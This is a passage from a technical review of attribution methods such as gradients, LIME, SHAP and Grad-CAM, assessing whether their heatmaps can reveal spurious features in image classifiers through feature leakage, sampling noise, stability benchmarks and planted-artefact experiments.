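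For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. An ordinary fully connected network did no better than random on Fashion-MNIST but had positive values on photographs of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks had positive values on all four datasets, and training with larger attack sizes raised them further. With $k$ at 20%, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

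The epsilon test is supposed to find spurious features, which carry information about the label. The negative values therefore don't support the test, since they seem to show that large gradients mark uninformative pixels. The positive values for robust networks don't prove good behaviour either, because a map that highlighted every lake would also score well if lakes predict ducks.

DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, and it can't rank features that all carry the same information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) argues that tests of this type can miss real differences between attribution methods because they remove each pixel completely or not at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that filling in the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. But Shah and colleagues repeated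 the CIFAR-10 test with random noise instead of black and got the same result.

The BlockMNIST dataset was designed so that the informative region of each image is known. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image and has no information about the label. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged.

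The gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the null block was highlighted because other images have a digit in that position, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by placing the digit at the top of every image and training new ordinary networks. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit.

A sum of five inputs reproduces the effect. Let $f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$, and suppose that every image has a signal of 1 or −1, depending on its label, in one of the five positions and zeros elsewhere. For an image with a 1 in the third position, the gradient is 1 at all five positions, although the other four contribute nothing to the output. The gradient is nonzero at those four because a signal in any of them would have changed the output. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks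 with one hidden layer. On data of this form, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where a signal can occur and zero where a signal never occurs.

The example also suggests why adversarial training helps, though Shah and colleagues leave the general mechanism to future work. An attacker who can lower each input by 0.35 reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the label. If the function instead counts only the part of each input beyond 0.35, the same attack on the same image lowers the output only from 0.65 to 0.30, and the gradient is zero at the four empty positions. In an experiment with ten positions, five of which could contain the signal, an ordinary network gave equal gradients to all five, while a network trained against attacks of size 0.35 highlighted only the position with the signal.

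Leakage causes false alarms in the epsilon test. If ducks swim on the left in some photographs and on the right in others, empty water on the right can have a large gradient because the network would react to a duck there. The test would flag the water, and a reader would conclude that the network relies on lakes when it may be ignoring them.

Switching to another attribution method doesn't reliably solve this. Shah and colleagues found leakage on ordinary networks with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods. One of those three, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and records the change in output, so the null block may have affected the raw scores even where the predicted label stayed the same.

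Later papers confirm the observation but sometimes misinterpret it. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) both use BlockMNIST to study reliance on irrelevant patterns. The second finds substantial leakage in a highly accurate network. Editing the network with a single cleaned image reduced the leakage more than fine-tuning on 20 did. But a highlighted null block is weak evidence that the network relied on it, because blanking it out had little effect in Shah and colleagues' experiments. A correction that removes the highlight may improve the attribution map without changing which features the network uses.

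*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training usually makes the maps sparser and steadier when the input changes slightly, but also finds that they can change noticeably under alterations that leave the prediction the same. A robust network's cleaner map still has to be read together with the background tests. If an $\ell_2$-trained duck classifier has large gradients on the lake, they are less likely to come from leakage than in an ordinary network, and more likely to reflect real reliance on the lake.

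## Whether unstable attributions mark spurious features

The third condition of the LIME rule flags a feature when the variance of its attribution score across slightly altered copies of the image exceeds delta. The idea seems to be that a network that relies on relevant features should still rely on them when the image gets a little darker or noisier.

A score can vary even when the network uses the same features. LIME hides random sets of superpixels, so two runs on the same photograph give different scores. An attribution method can also react to a change that doesn't affect the network, for example by drawing the superpixels differently on a noisy copy. But a score may instead vary because the network uses different features in different copies, perhaps relying on the water when noise blurs the duck's plumage.

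Repeating LIME on each copy makes it possible to separate out the sampling noise, because the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(v_j\mid\text{copy})\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v_j\mid\text{copy}]\bigr)$$

The first part is the variance between runs on one copy, averaged over the copies. Suppose the score of the duck's head has a total variance of 0.0025, and the variance between runs on one copy averages 0.002. Sampling then accounts for 80% of the total, leaving 0.0005 for the method and the network together. Wang and colleagues threshold the total variance, and they don't describe repeated runs or specify how many copies to make.

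Even a real change in how much the network relies on each feature doesn't single out the spurious one. Suppose a network uses only the head and the water, its output is 0.9 on every copy, and the two scores always add up to 0.9. Any credit the head loses goes to the water, so the two scores have the same variance. If half of the copies shift 0.4 of the credit from the head to the water, each variance is 0.04, and delta flags either both features or neither. With more features the variances can differ, but the changes in the scores must still sum to zero.

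### Sampling noise in LIME

Tan and colleagues ran LIME with 10 random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from different runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. With LIME's default settings and over 2,000 altered images per run, the index was about 0.4, meaning two runs shared roughly 11 of their top 20 superpixels.

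They blame the locality weights. In their formula, an image with 10 of its 20 superpixels hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. An image with one hidden gets about $10^{-7}$, and only about one random image in 50,000 has so few hidden. Almost every sample therefore has almost no effect on the fit, and the penalty on large coefficients pulls all the scores towards zero. Their variance is then also tiny, so every superpixel could pass the delta condition even though the ranking is largely arbitrary.

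The severity of the problem may depend on the implementation. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the default weight uses a different distance. If a share $t$ of the superpixels is hidden, the weight is

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. An image with half its superpixels hidden then keeps a weight of 0.50. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) also gives a milder picture. Its experiment repeated LIME 10 times on each of 100 images with the superpixels fixed, and compared how the runs ranked the ten most important superpixels. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, LIME scored 0.889. LIME-G, a variant from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) that fills hidden patches with synthesised content instead of grey, scored 0.723. So a change in what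 covers the hidden patches can make the scores less repeatable.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the number of altered images grows, so taking more samples reduces the noise. Their bound on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. This bound is very loose (it contains a factor of about $6\times10^{27}$ at the default width), and LIME needs far fewer samples in practice.

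The sampling variance of a regression coefficient is usually inversely proportional to the number of samples. A score with a sampling variance of 0.0025 from 1,000 altered images should have a variance of about 0.0006 from 4,000. With delta at 0.001, the extra samples would remove the flag, although the classifier and the photograph are the same. When variance is high for this reason, LIME should be run with more samples, and the feature should not be masked. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to choose the number of samples. In its motivating example, ordinary LIME selected five features in each of 100 runs on one case from a table of breast cancer data, but only three features were selected consistently.

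*SAM* (2020) found that adversarial training did not consistently reduce LIME's instability, though it should have if the instability came mainly from fragile features in the network. The paper suggests this is because adversarially trained networks resist small changes to pixels but not LIME's removal of whole patches.

### How superpixels change the scores

The number of superpixels matters because LIME hides each one with probability one half. With 100 superpixels, about 95% of the altered images have between 40 and 60 hidden, and the chance of hiding ten or fewer is about $10^{-17}$. LIME therefore uses almost no images close to the original. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that the explanations become more confused as the number of superpixels rises from 50 to 200.

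In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of different ways of dividing an image. They repeatedly explained a ResNet-50's classifications of scanned documents, changing only the random samples between runs. The table gives the average rank correlation between runs and the results of two tests of whether the highlighted regions affect the output. The insertion test reveals regions from the highest score to the lowest, and the deletion test hides them in the same order. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

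| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels (LIME's default) | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The classifier was the same in every row, so the differences in agreement come from LIME. The 4 × 4 grid was the most repeatable division, but the text boxes were more accurate on both tests.

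Altering the image adds another problem, because noise can change where the superpixels form. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that this changes which areas LIME marks as relevant. A formula from Garreau and Mardaoui shows how large the effect can be. When the locality weights are nearly equal, the score of superpixel $j$ is approximately

$$v_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[F\mid j\text{ visible}]-\mathbb{E}[F]\bigr)$$

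Take a detector that outputs 1 if the whole of a duck's bill is visible and 0 otherwise. If the bill lies across $p$ superpixels, all of them are visible with probability $2^{-p}$, or $2^{-(p-1)}$ once superpixel $j$ is known to be visible. Each of the $p$ superpixels therefore scores

$$v_j=2\,\bigl(2^{-(p-1)}-2^{-p}\bigr)=2^{-(p-1)}$$

A superpixel that contains the whole bill gets a score of 1. If the boundary moves so that a sliver of the bill falls into the neighbouring superpixel, each gets 0.5. If this happens in half of the altered copies, the variance of the original superpixel's score is 0.0625, far above a delta of 0.001. Yet the detector used the whole bill in every copy, and the bill is a core feature.

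Anyone computing the variance also has to match superpixels between copies, because superpixel 17 may cover the duck's bill in one copy and the water in another. Dividing the original photograph once and reusing that division for every copy avoids both difficulties, at least when the alteration doesn't move the duck.

### A benchmark that leaves out changed predictions

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements. This benchmark compares the heatmap of an image with the heatmap of an altered copy. It tests Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), Grad-CAM and LIME on four network designs, using about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It applies five alterations, each at a single strength: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 1.5-fold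 increase in brightness, random noise, and heavy JPEG compression.

The benchmark compares two heatmaps only if the network's top prediction is the same for both images. Suppose a brighter copy of the duck photograph makes the network predict "goose". The heatmap for "goose" should differ from the heatmap for "duck", so the network's sensitivity to brightness can produce a large difference even if the attribution method works perfectly. Explaining the "duck" output for both images doesn't solve this, because if that output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, scores that add up to the output must fall by 0.6 in total. Wang and colleagues don't describe filtering out copies with a different top prediction, so their variance can include copies for which the top prediction changed.

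The output can change even when the top prediction stays the same, since confidence in "duck" could fall from 0.95 to 0.5 and "duck" could still come first. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this and suggest limiting the change in confidence as an extension.

The filter removed most of the data. On average, the top prediction stayed the same for 34.5% of images after noise and 30.9% after rotation, but for only 0.8% after brightening, 1.0% after compression and 0.1% after the shift. These figures are hard to accept. The paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest rates it lists for the five alterations average only about 41%. Networks trained on ImageNet usually learn from randomly cropped photographs, so it would also be surprising if a 20-pixel shift changed nearly every prediction.

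For the pairs that remain, the benchmark reports three measures. Structural similarity compares local patterns in the two heatmaps. Rank correlation compares the order of all the scores and is rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 100 highest values in each heatmap. The table gives the ImageNet results and the average of the three measures.

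| Method | Structural similarity | Rescaled rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the relative ranking of features comparatively well, but its score of 0.582 is rescaled and corresponds to an ordinary correlation of just 0.16. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.603 corresponds to 0.21. Only Grad-CAM, at 0.93, mostly preserved the order.

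The top-100 overlap is a poor measure for LIME. Each heatmap has 150,528 values, and an average superpixel covers about 1,500 of them, all with the same score. The top 100 will therefore usually be an arbitrary part of a single superpixel. The benchmark also does not include repeat runs of LIME on the unaltered image, so sampling noise may explain part of LIME's poor result.

Grad-CAM had the highest average on all three datasets and with all four network designs. The ImageNet figures deserve the most weight, because the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged sevenfold and classified into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for COCO each network received a new final layer but no training on that dataset. Even the ImageNet figures seem inconsistent, since Grad-CAM's average is 0.722 but the text gives 0.790 for its lowest-scoring network.

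Grad-CAM's lead in stability probably comes largely from its low resolution. Its maps had only 7 by 7 cells, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar think smooths out local changes. The same networks and photographs give stable attributions with Grad-CAM and unstable ones with LIME, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that instability is a property of the network's features.

Rotation produced less stable heatmaps than noise did, but this may be because the comparison didn't correct for the rotation. The paper doesn't describe turning the second heatmap back before comparing it with the first. Without that step, if the duck rotates by 15 degrees and the heatmap rotates exactly with it, the two maps no longer line up, and a perfect explanation gets a lower stability score.

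### Why raw variance penalises large scores

Suppose repeated measurements give the following scores for three features of the duck photograph, of which only the head is relevant. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Variance | Deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |
| Patch of sky | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Reed that the network ignores | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 20 |

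With delta at 0.001, the rule flags only the head. The head's score varies by just 10%, but 10% of a large score is more than 100% of a very small one. The delta condition therefore tends to flag the features that the network uses most, as the tau condition already does.

The variance also depends on the units. Explaining percentages instead of probabilities multiplies every attribution score by 100 and every variance by 10,000. A delta chosen for probabilities would be useless for the network's raw scores.

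Dividing the standard deviation by the size of the mean solves the problem of units, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the sky but not the head. But the ratio grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. The reed has by far the highest ratio in the table because the network does not use it, so its mean is near zero. In a photograph with 100 superpixels, most may have little effect on the output, and a threshold on the ratio would flag many of them.

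Adding a constant to the denominator limits the ratio. With a constant of 0.05, the three values become about 0.09, 0.29 and 0.39, so the reed still comes out worst. The user also has another threshold to choose. Rank correlation doesn't depend on units, but it describes a whole heatmap and can't flag a single feature. It also gives the order of near-zero scores as much weight as the order of large ones, which may be why *Inpainting Insights* compares only the ten most important superpixels.

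### Stable scores on spurious features

Even with a better measure of instability, researchers would still have to show that spurious features have less stable scores than core ones. The opposite is plausible in some cases. A hospital tag with the same shape, brightness and position on every radiograph can produce a very steady score in a network that relies on it. The signs of arthritis differ from knee to knee and may be faint, so noise could easily disturb their scores.

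A lake has a similar advantage because it is large. The benchmark's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 per pixel value. Averaging reduces this to about 0.005 over 1,024 values of water, but only to about 0.04 over 16 values of a duck's bill. A network that detects water from its average colour would therefore get a steadier signal from the lake than from the bill. In an image of a large animal with a small watermark, size would favour the core feature instead.

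A lake can even have a stable score of zero. By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its average colour, as Garreau and Mardaoui explain. If a patch of water is perfectly uniform, hiding it changes nothing, so apart from sampling noise its score is zero in every copy. The patch passes both the tau and delta conditions, although replacing the whole lake with grass might change the prediction.

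Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that a perfectly stable method may still attribute predictions to irrelevant features. Their benchmark compares attribution methods and doesn't separate objects from backgrounds, so it can't show which of the two receives less stable attributions.

A limited search found no study that measures instability separately for known core and known spurious features. The closest evidence weighs against the delta condition. Telnoff and colleagues used documents whose printed identification codes are a known shortcut for classifiers trained on them. They report that the more stable, document-based divisions of the page exposed reliance on these codes, while superpixels often obscured it. Their agreement figures cover all the regions of a page together, so it is unclear how stable the codes' own scores are.

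*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looks for consistent patterns instead of unstable ones. It divides heatmaps into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses correlations between the rankings to test for shortcuts across a whole dataset. The correlations were consistent across networks trained from different random starting points.

Retraining can also reverse the attribution ranking of two correlated features, such as the duck's head and the lake. *The Attribution Impossibility* surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 52. This kind of instability affects both features in a pair, so it can't show which one is spurious.

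A direct test would need images in which the experimenters know the core and spurious features and can measure how much the network relies on each. They would fix the superpixels, repeat LIME on every copy of an image to subtract the sampling noise, and discard copies that changed the network's output. They would also have to compare core and spurious features that the network relies on equally, because otherwise a difference in variance might only reflect a difference in the size of the scores.

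## Experiments with planted features and with human readers

Researchers can know which feature is spurious if they add it to the training images themselves. Suppose they paste a small red square into one corner of every duck photograph and no others. The square predicts the label perfectly but is not part of a duck, and the researchers know exactly which pixels it covers. They can also measure how much the classifier relies on it by pasting the square onto a goose photograph, or erasing it from a duck photograph, and recording how the output changes. They can then tell whether an attribution score for the square is right, which is much harder to do for a lake in an ordinary photograph.

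### Making sure that the network uses the artefact

Planting an artefact doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on it, and a score near zero is correct if the network ignores it.

Early experiments didn't always establish which features a network used. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built images and networks in which some features were meant to matter more, and found that certain methods tended to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to part of this ground truth because a network trained to recognise backgrounds may ignore an object in front of them, even if the object predicts the background perfectly. They also checked a set of dog and bird pictures in which each animal always had the same kind of background. A network trained on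 these pictures could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so a correct heatmap didn't have to highlight only the background.

Adebayo and colleagues measure how much a network relies on an artefact with a spurious score, the proportion of images from other predicted classes that switch to the artefact's class when they add the artefact. They call a network spurious if this score is above 0.85 for one of their artefacts, and normal if it is below 0.1 for all of them. Their experiments therefore compare near-total reliance with almost none, and leave out the networks in between.

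Zhou and colleagues instead force the network to use the artefact. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the artefact according to the resulting label. Without the artefact, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the original image carries no information about the label, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the artefact. On a test set of 200 images, a classifier that ignored the artefact would have a probability of about $10^{-44}$ of reaching 95% accuracy.

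### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues planted three artefacts in images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They used hand radiographs, which the networks sorted into five stages of bone development; knee radiographs, which the networks graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. They paired each artefact with a single class. The tag, for example, appeared on hand radiographs of children before puberty.

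They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They treated a heatmap for a spurious network as correct if it highlighted the artefact and nothing else. Four measures compare pairs of heatmaps:

- **K-SSD** (known spurious signal detection) compares the spurious network's heatmap for an image containing the artefact with the correct heatmap. A high value is good.
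- **CCM** (cause for concern) compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for images without the artefact. A high value is bad, because someone looking at such images would get no warning.
- **FAM** (false alarm) compares the heatmaps of the two networks for images with the artefact. A high value is bad, because the normal network looks as suspicious as the spurious one.
- **FAM-GT** compares the normal network's heatmap for an image with the artefact with the heatmap that would be correct for the spurious network. A high value is again bad.

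All four use the structural similarity index (SSIM), on which identical images score 1. The table gives the results for the tag, averaged over five networks of each kind.

| Images | Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
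| Bone age | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knee | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
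| Dog breeds | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The K-SSD values are less encouraging when compared with FAM-GT. A heatmap can help detect a spurious network only if it matches the tag better (K-SSD) than a normal network's heatmap does (FAM-GT). On the bone-age images, Integrated Gradients leaves a usable gap, 0.67 against 0.46. On the knees, SmoothGrad leaves almost none, 0.49 against 0.48. On the dogs, the gradient heatmap from the normal network matches the tag better (0.76) than the one from the spurious network does (0.71). The standard errors are about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain this reversal. Any similarity threshold low enough to flag the dog network that uses the tag would also flag the one that ignores it.

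Guided Backpropagation has the highest K-SSD on all three datasets, but its heatmaps for spurious and normal networks are also the most alike. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type hardly depend on the later layers of a network. Such a method could outline a crisp hospital tag whether or not the network uses it.

The stripes gave similar results to the tag. For the blur, K-SSD was only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps hardly matched the blurred region even when the network depended on it. (An appendix table reports 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on the bone-age images, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two.)

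In a side experiment, Adebayo and colleagues ran image segmentation algorithms on the altered images. The algorithms isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME, but LIME also needs a segmentation step. If a superpixel contains half a tag and part of a bone, its LIME score can't show which of the two the network used.

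They conclude that heatmaps can confirm a classifier's reliance on a visible artefact that someone already suspects, but are ineffective when the artefact is unknown and can suggest reliance where there is none. The strength of the numerical evidence for the last two claims depends on SSIM.

### Why image similarity is a poor yardstick

SSIM compares two images window by window. If the values in one window have mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$, those in the other have mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is their covariance, then

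$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. They also mean that two blank windows score exactly 1.

This matters because the correct heatmap for a tag is blank almost everywhere. Suppose a radiograph of 299 by 299 pixels has a tag of 60 by 30 pixels. With windows 11 pixels wide, only about 3% of the windows touch the tag, so a blank heatmap would score about 0.97 against the correct one. A normal network could therefore get a high FAM-GT because its heatmap is faint outside the tag, even if the heatmap gives the tag no weight. Adebayo and colleagues interpret FAM-GT values above 0.4 as a sign that the methods attribute the prediction to a tag the network ignores. Some of the heatmaps may well do that, but the similarity score isn't enough to show it.

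The same property could partly explain the poor result for the blur. The correct heatmap for a blurred background covers a large area, so a sparse heatmap that matches the tag well would match the blur badly.

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high, partly because two images of random noise score close to zero. A heatmap with no information in it would be a more useful baseline, and Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) provided one in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They constructed ideal heatmaps for a network that distinguishes hearts from ovals and relies on a planted stripe, then made noisy versions and purely random heatmaps.

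| Constructed heatmaps | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | Accuracy of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

Random heatmaps reached a K-SSD of 0.965, and CCM and FAM hardly distinguished random heatmaps from ideal ones. All three would have passed the usual cut-off of 0.75 for "high similarity".

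The CCM results are also hard to interpret because they include no comparison between two normal networks trained from different starting points. On clean images, the tag experiments gave CCM values of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is mostly weak similarity by the rule of thumb. This suggests that the spurious and normal networks produced visibly different heatmaps, so a careful reader might have noticed something. But two normal networks might differ just as much, so these values can neither support nor refute the claim that heatmaps fail to reveal an unknown artefact.

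### Using a second classifier to read the heatmaps

The last column of the table gives the explainer divergence score, which Cardozo and colleagues propose as an alternative. They train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from new networks, and guessing gives 0.5.

The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is good enough, its average loss in bits is about

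$$1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the second classifier was seldom good enough for this to hold, so they report accuracy.

The researchers used images from dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a collection of rendered solid objects. The artefacts were a square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. They compared Integrated Gradients heatmaps with two other kinds of explanation: lists of influential training images, and concepts extracted from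 the network's internal activity.

| Images | Artefact | Heatmaps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every kind of explanation contained some information about whether the network was spurious. On 3dshapes, the heatmaps were enough to identify a spurious network almost every time. Accuracy was between 0.984 and 1.00 even for images that did not contain the artefact and did not belong to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would let a person tell whether the network was spurious.

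This result weakens the claim that heatmaps contain no trace of an unknown artefact, but it doesn't give an engineer a way to find one. The second classifier learned from 140 networks that its makers had already labelled spurious or normal, and every spurious one relied on the artefact that appeared in the test. An engineer who has a single network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it has no such training set.

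The classifier may also have detected a difference unrelated to the artefact's location. A network that can rely on a stripe has an easier task, so its gradients might be smaller everywhere. The classifier could then distinguish the two kinds of network, but a threshold on each region's score would not locate the stripe.

In a related approach, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares rankings of image blocks across three networks at a time, which keeps the location information that a single accuracy figure loses.

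Some artefacts cover the whole picture, so no heatmap could separate them from the object. One example is the sepia tone that LIME can't express. Another is the colour cast in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), whose planted shortcuts also include a patch and a background.

### Bird photographs with random labels

Zhou and colleagues avoid image similarity by measuring how much of the total attribution falls inside the region $R$ that the artefact can occupy:

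$$\text{share}(R)=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|v_i|}{\sum_i|v_i|}$$

A random heatmap's attribution share is roughly equal to the region's share of the image. If the network relies on nothing outside the region, the attribution share should be close to 1.

The researchers collected photographs of easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and kept or flipped each label at random. They then added one of five artefacts to the images in one of the two classes: a blur around the edge, a dimmed centre, a strip with shifted colours, a strip of noisy pixels, or a watermark. They trained 100 networks this way and analysed the 70 that classified more than 95% of the test images correctly.

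None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a share of 1. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. That is about halfway between a random heatmap and a correct one. Its performance also varied greatly between artefacts, so an engineer who had seen SHAP find a watermark could not assume that it would find a blur.

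Requiring a share of 1 may be too strict. High accuracy shows that features outside the region seldom change the predicted label, but the gradient and some other methods explain the network's raw score, which can vary with the bird's plumage without changing the label. A little attribution outside the region may therefore be correct. That seems unlikely to account for 31%, though, and it would not explain the differences between artefacts.

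LIME also has a problem with faint artefacts, because a segmentation algorithm may not separate them from their surroundings. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each artefact was while keeping its region the same. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, with more visible marks receiving larger shares of the attribution. Anyone looking for hidden artefacts needs the opposite trend, since people can already see the more visible watermarks.

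The random labels make the correct answer clear, but with $r=0.5$ no part of the bird predicts the label, so the experiment can't test whether a threshold would wrongly flag a useful core feature. A method could pass this test perfectly and still give a duck's head and a lake the same score.

Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1, which lets the network use both the bird and the artefact. The right division of credit is then less obvious. They used Shapley's rule, applied to accuracy, to set a lower limit on the artefact's share for a network with accuracy $p$:

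$$\text{share of artefact}\;\ge\;\frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}$$

For a perfect classifier and $r=0.8$, the limit is 0.7. As $r$ rose, SHAP's share for the watermark fell clearly, as expected if the network started to use the bird as well. No method showed this pattern for the other artefacts, not even SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. The gradient stayed within the permitted range for watermarks, but only on images that contained one.

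### Whether scores rise with reliance

A fixed threshold on the score makes more sense if the score rises as the network relies more on a feature. Zhou and colleagues checked this by computing heatmaps throughout training. With random labels, a network can only become more accurate by using the artefact more, so the artefact's share should rise with accuracy. It rose consistently for SHAP on watermarks, but for most other combinations of method and artefact, the rise was slight or hidden by noise.

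*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied reliance in another way, by adding a watermark associated with the label "zebra" to different proportions of the training images in a horse-versus-zebra task. It measured reliance as the difference in accuracy between test images with and without the watermark. It measured attribution as the watermark's average rank among 12 image segments under layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

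When a quarter of the images had the watermark, its average rank was already about 2.3, but removing it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. With more watermarked images, the rank improved slightly, to 1.5, while the change in accuracy rose to 50%. By then the network was using only the watermark, labeling every image that had it a zebra and all others horses.

A rule that flagged the three highest-ranking segments would have caught the watermark in both situations. The rank is therefore useful as an early warning, since an ordinary accuracy test might miss a change of 3.6%. But an engineer can't tell from the rank whether the problem is minor or dominates the network's predictions.

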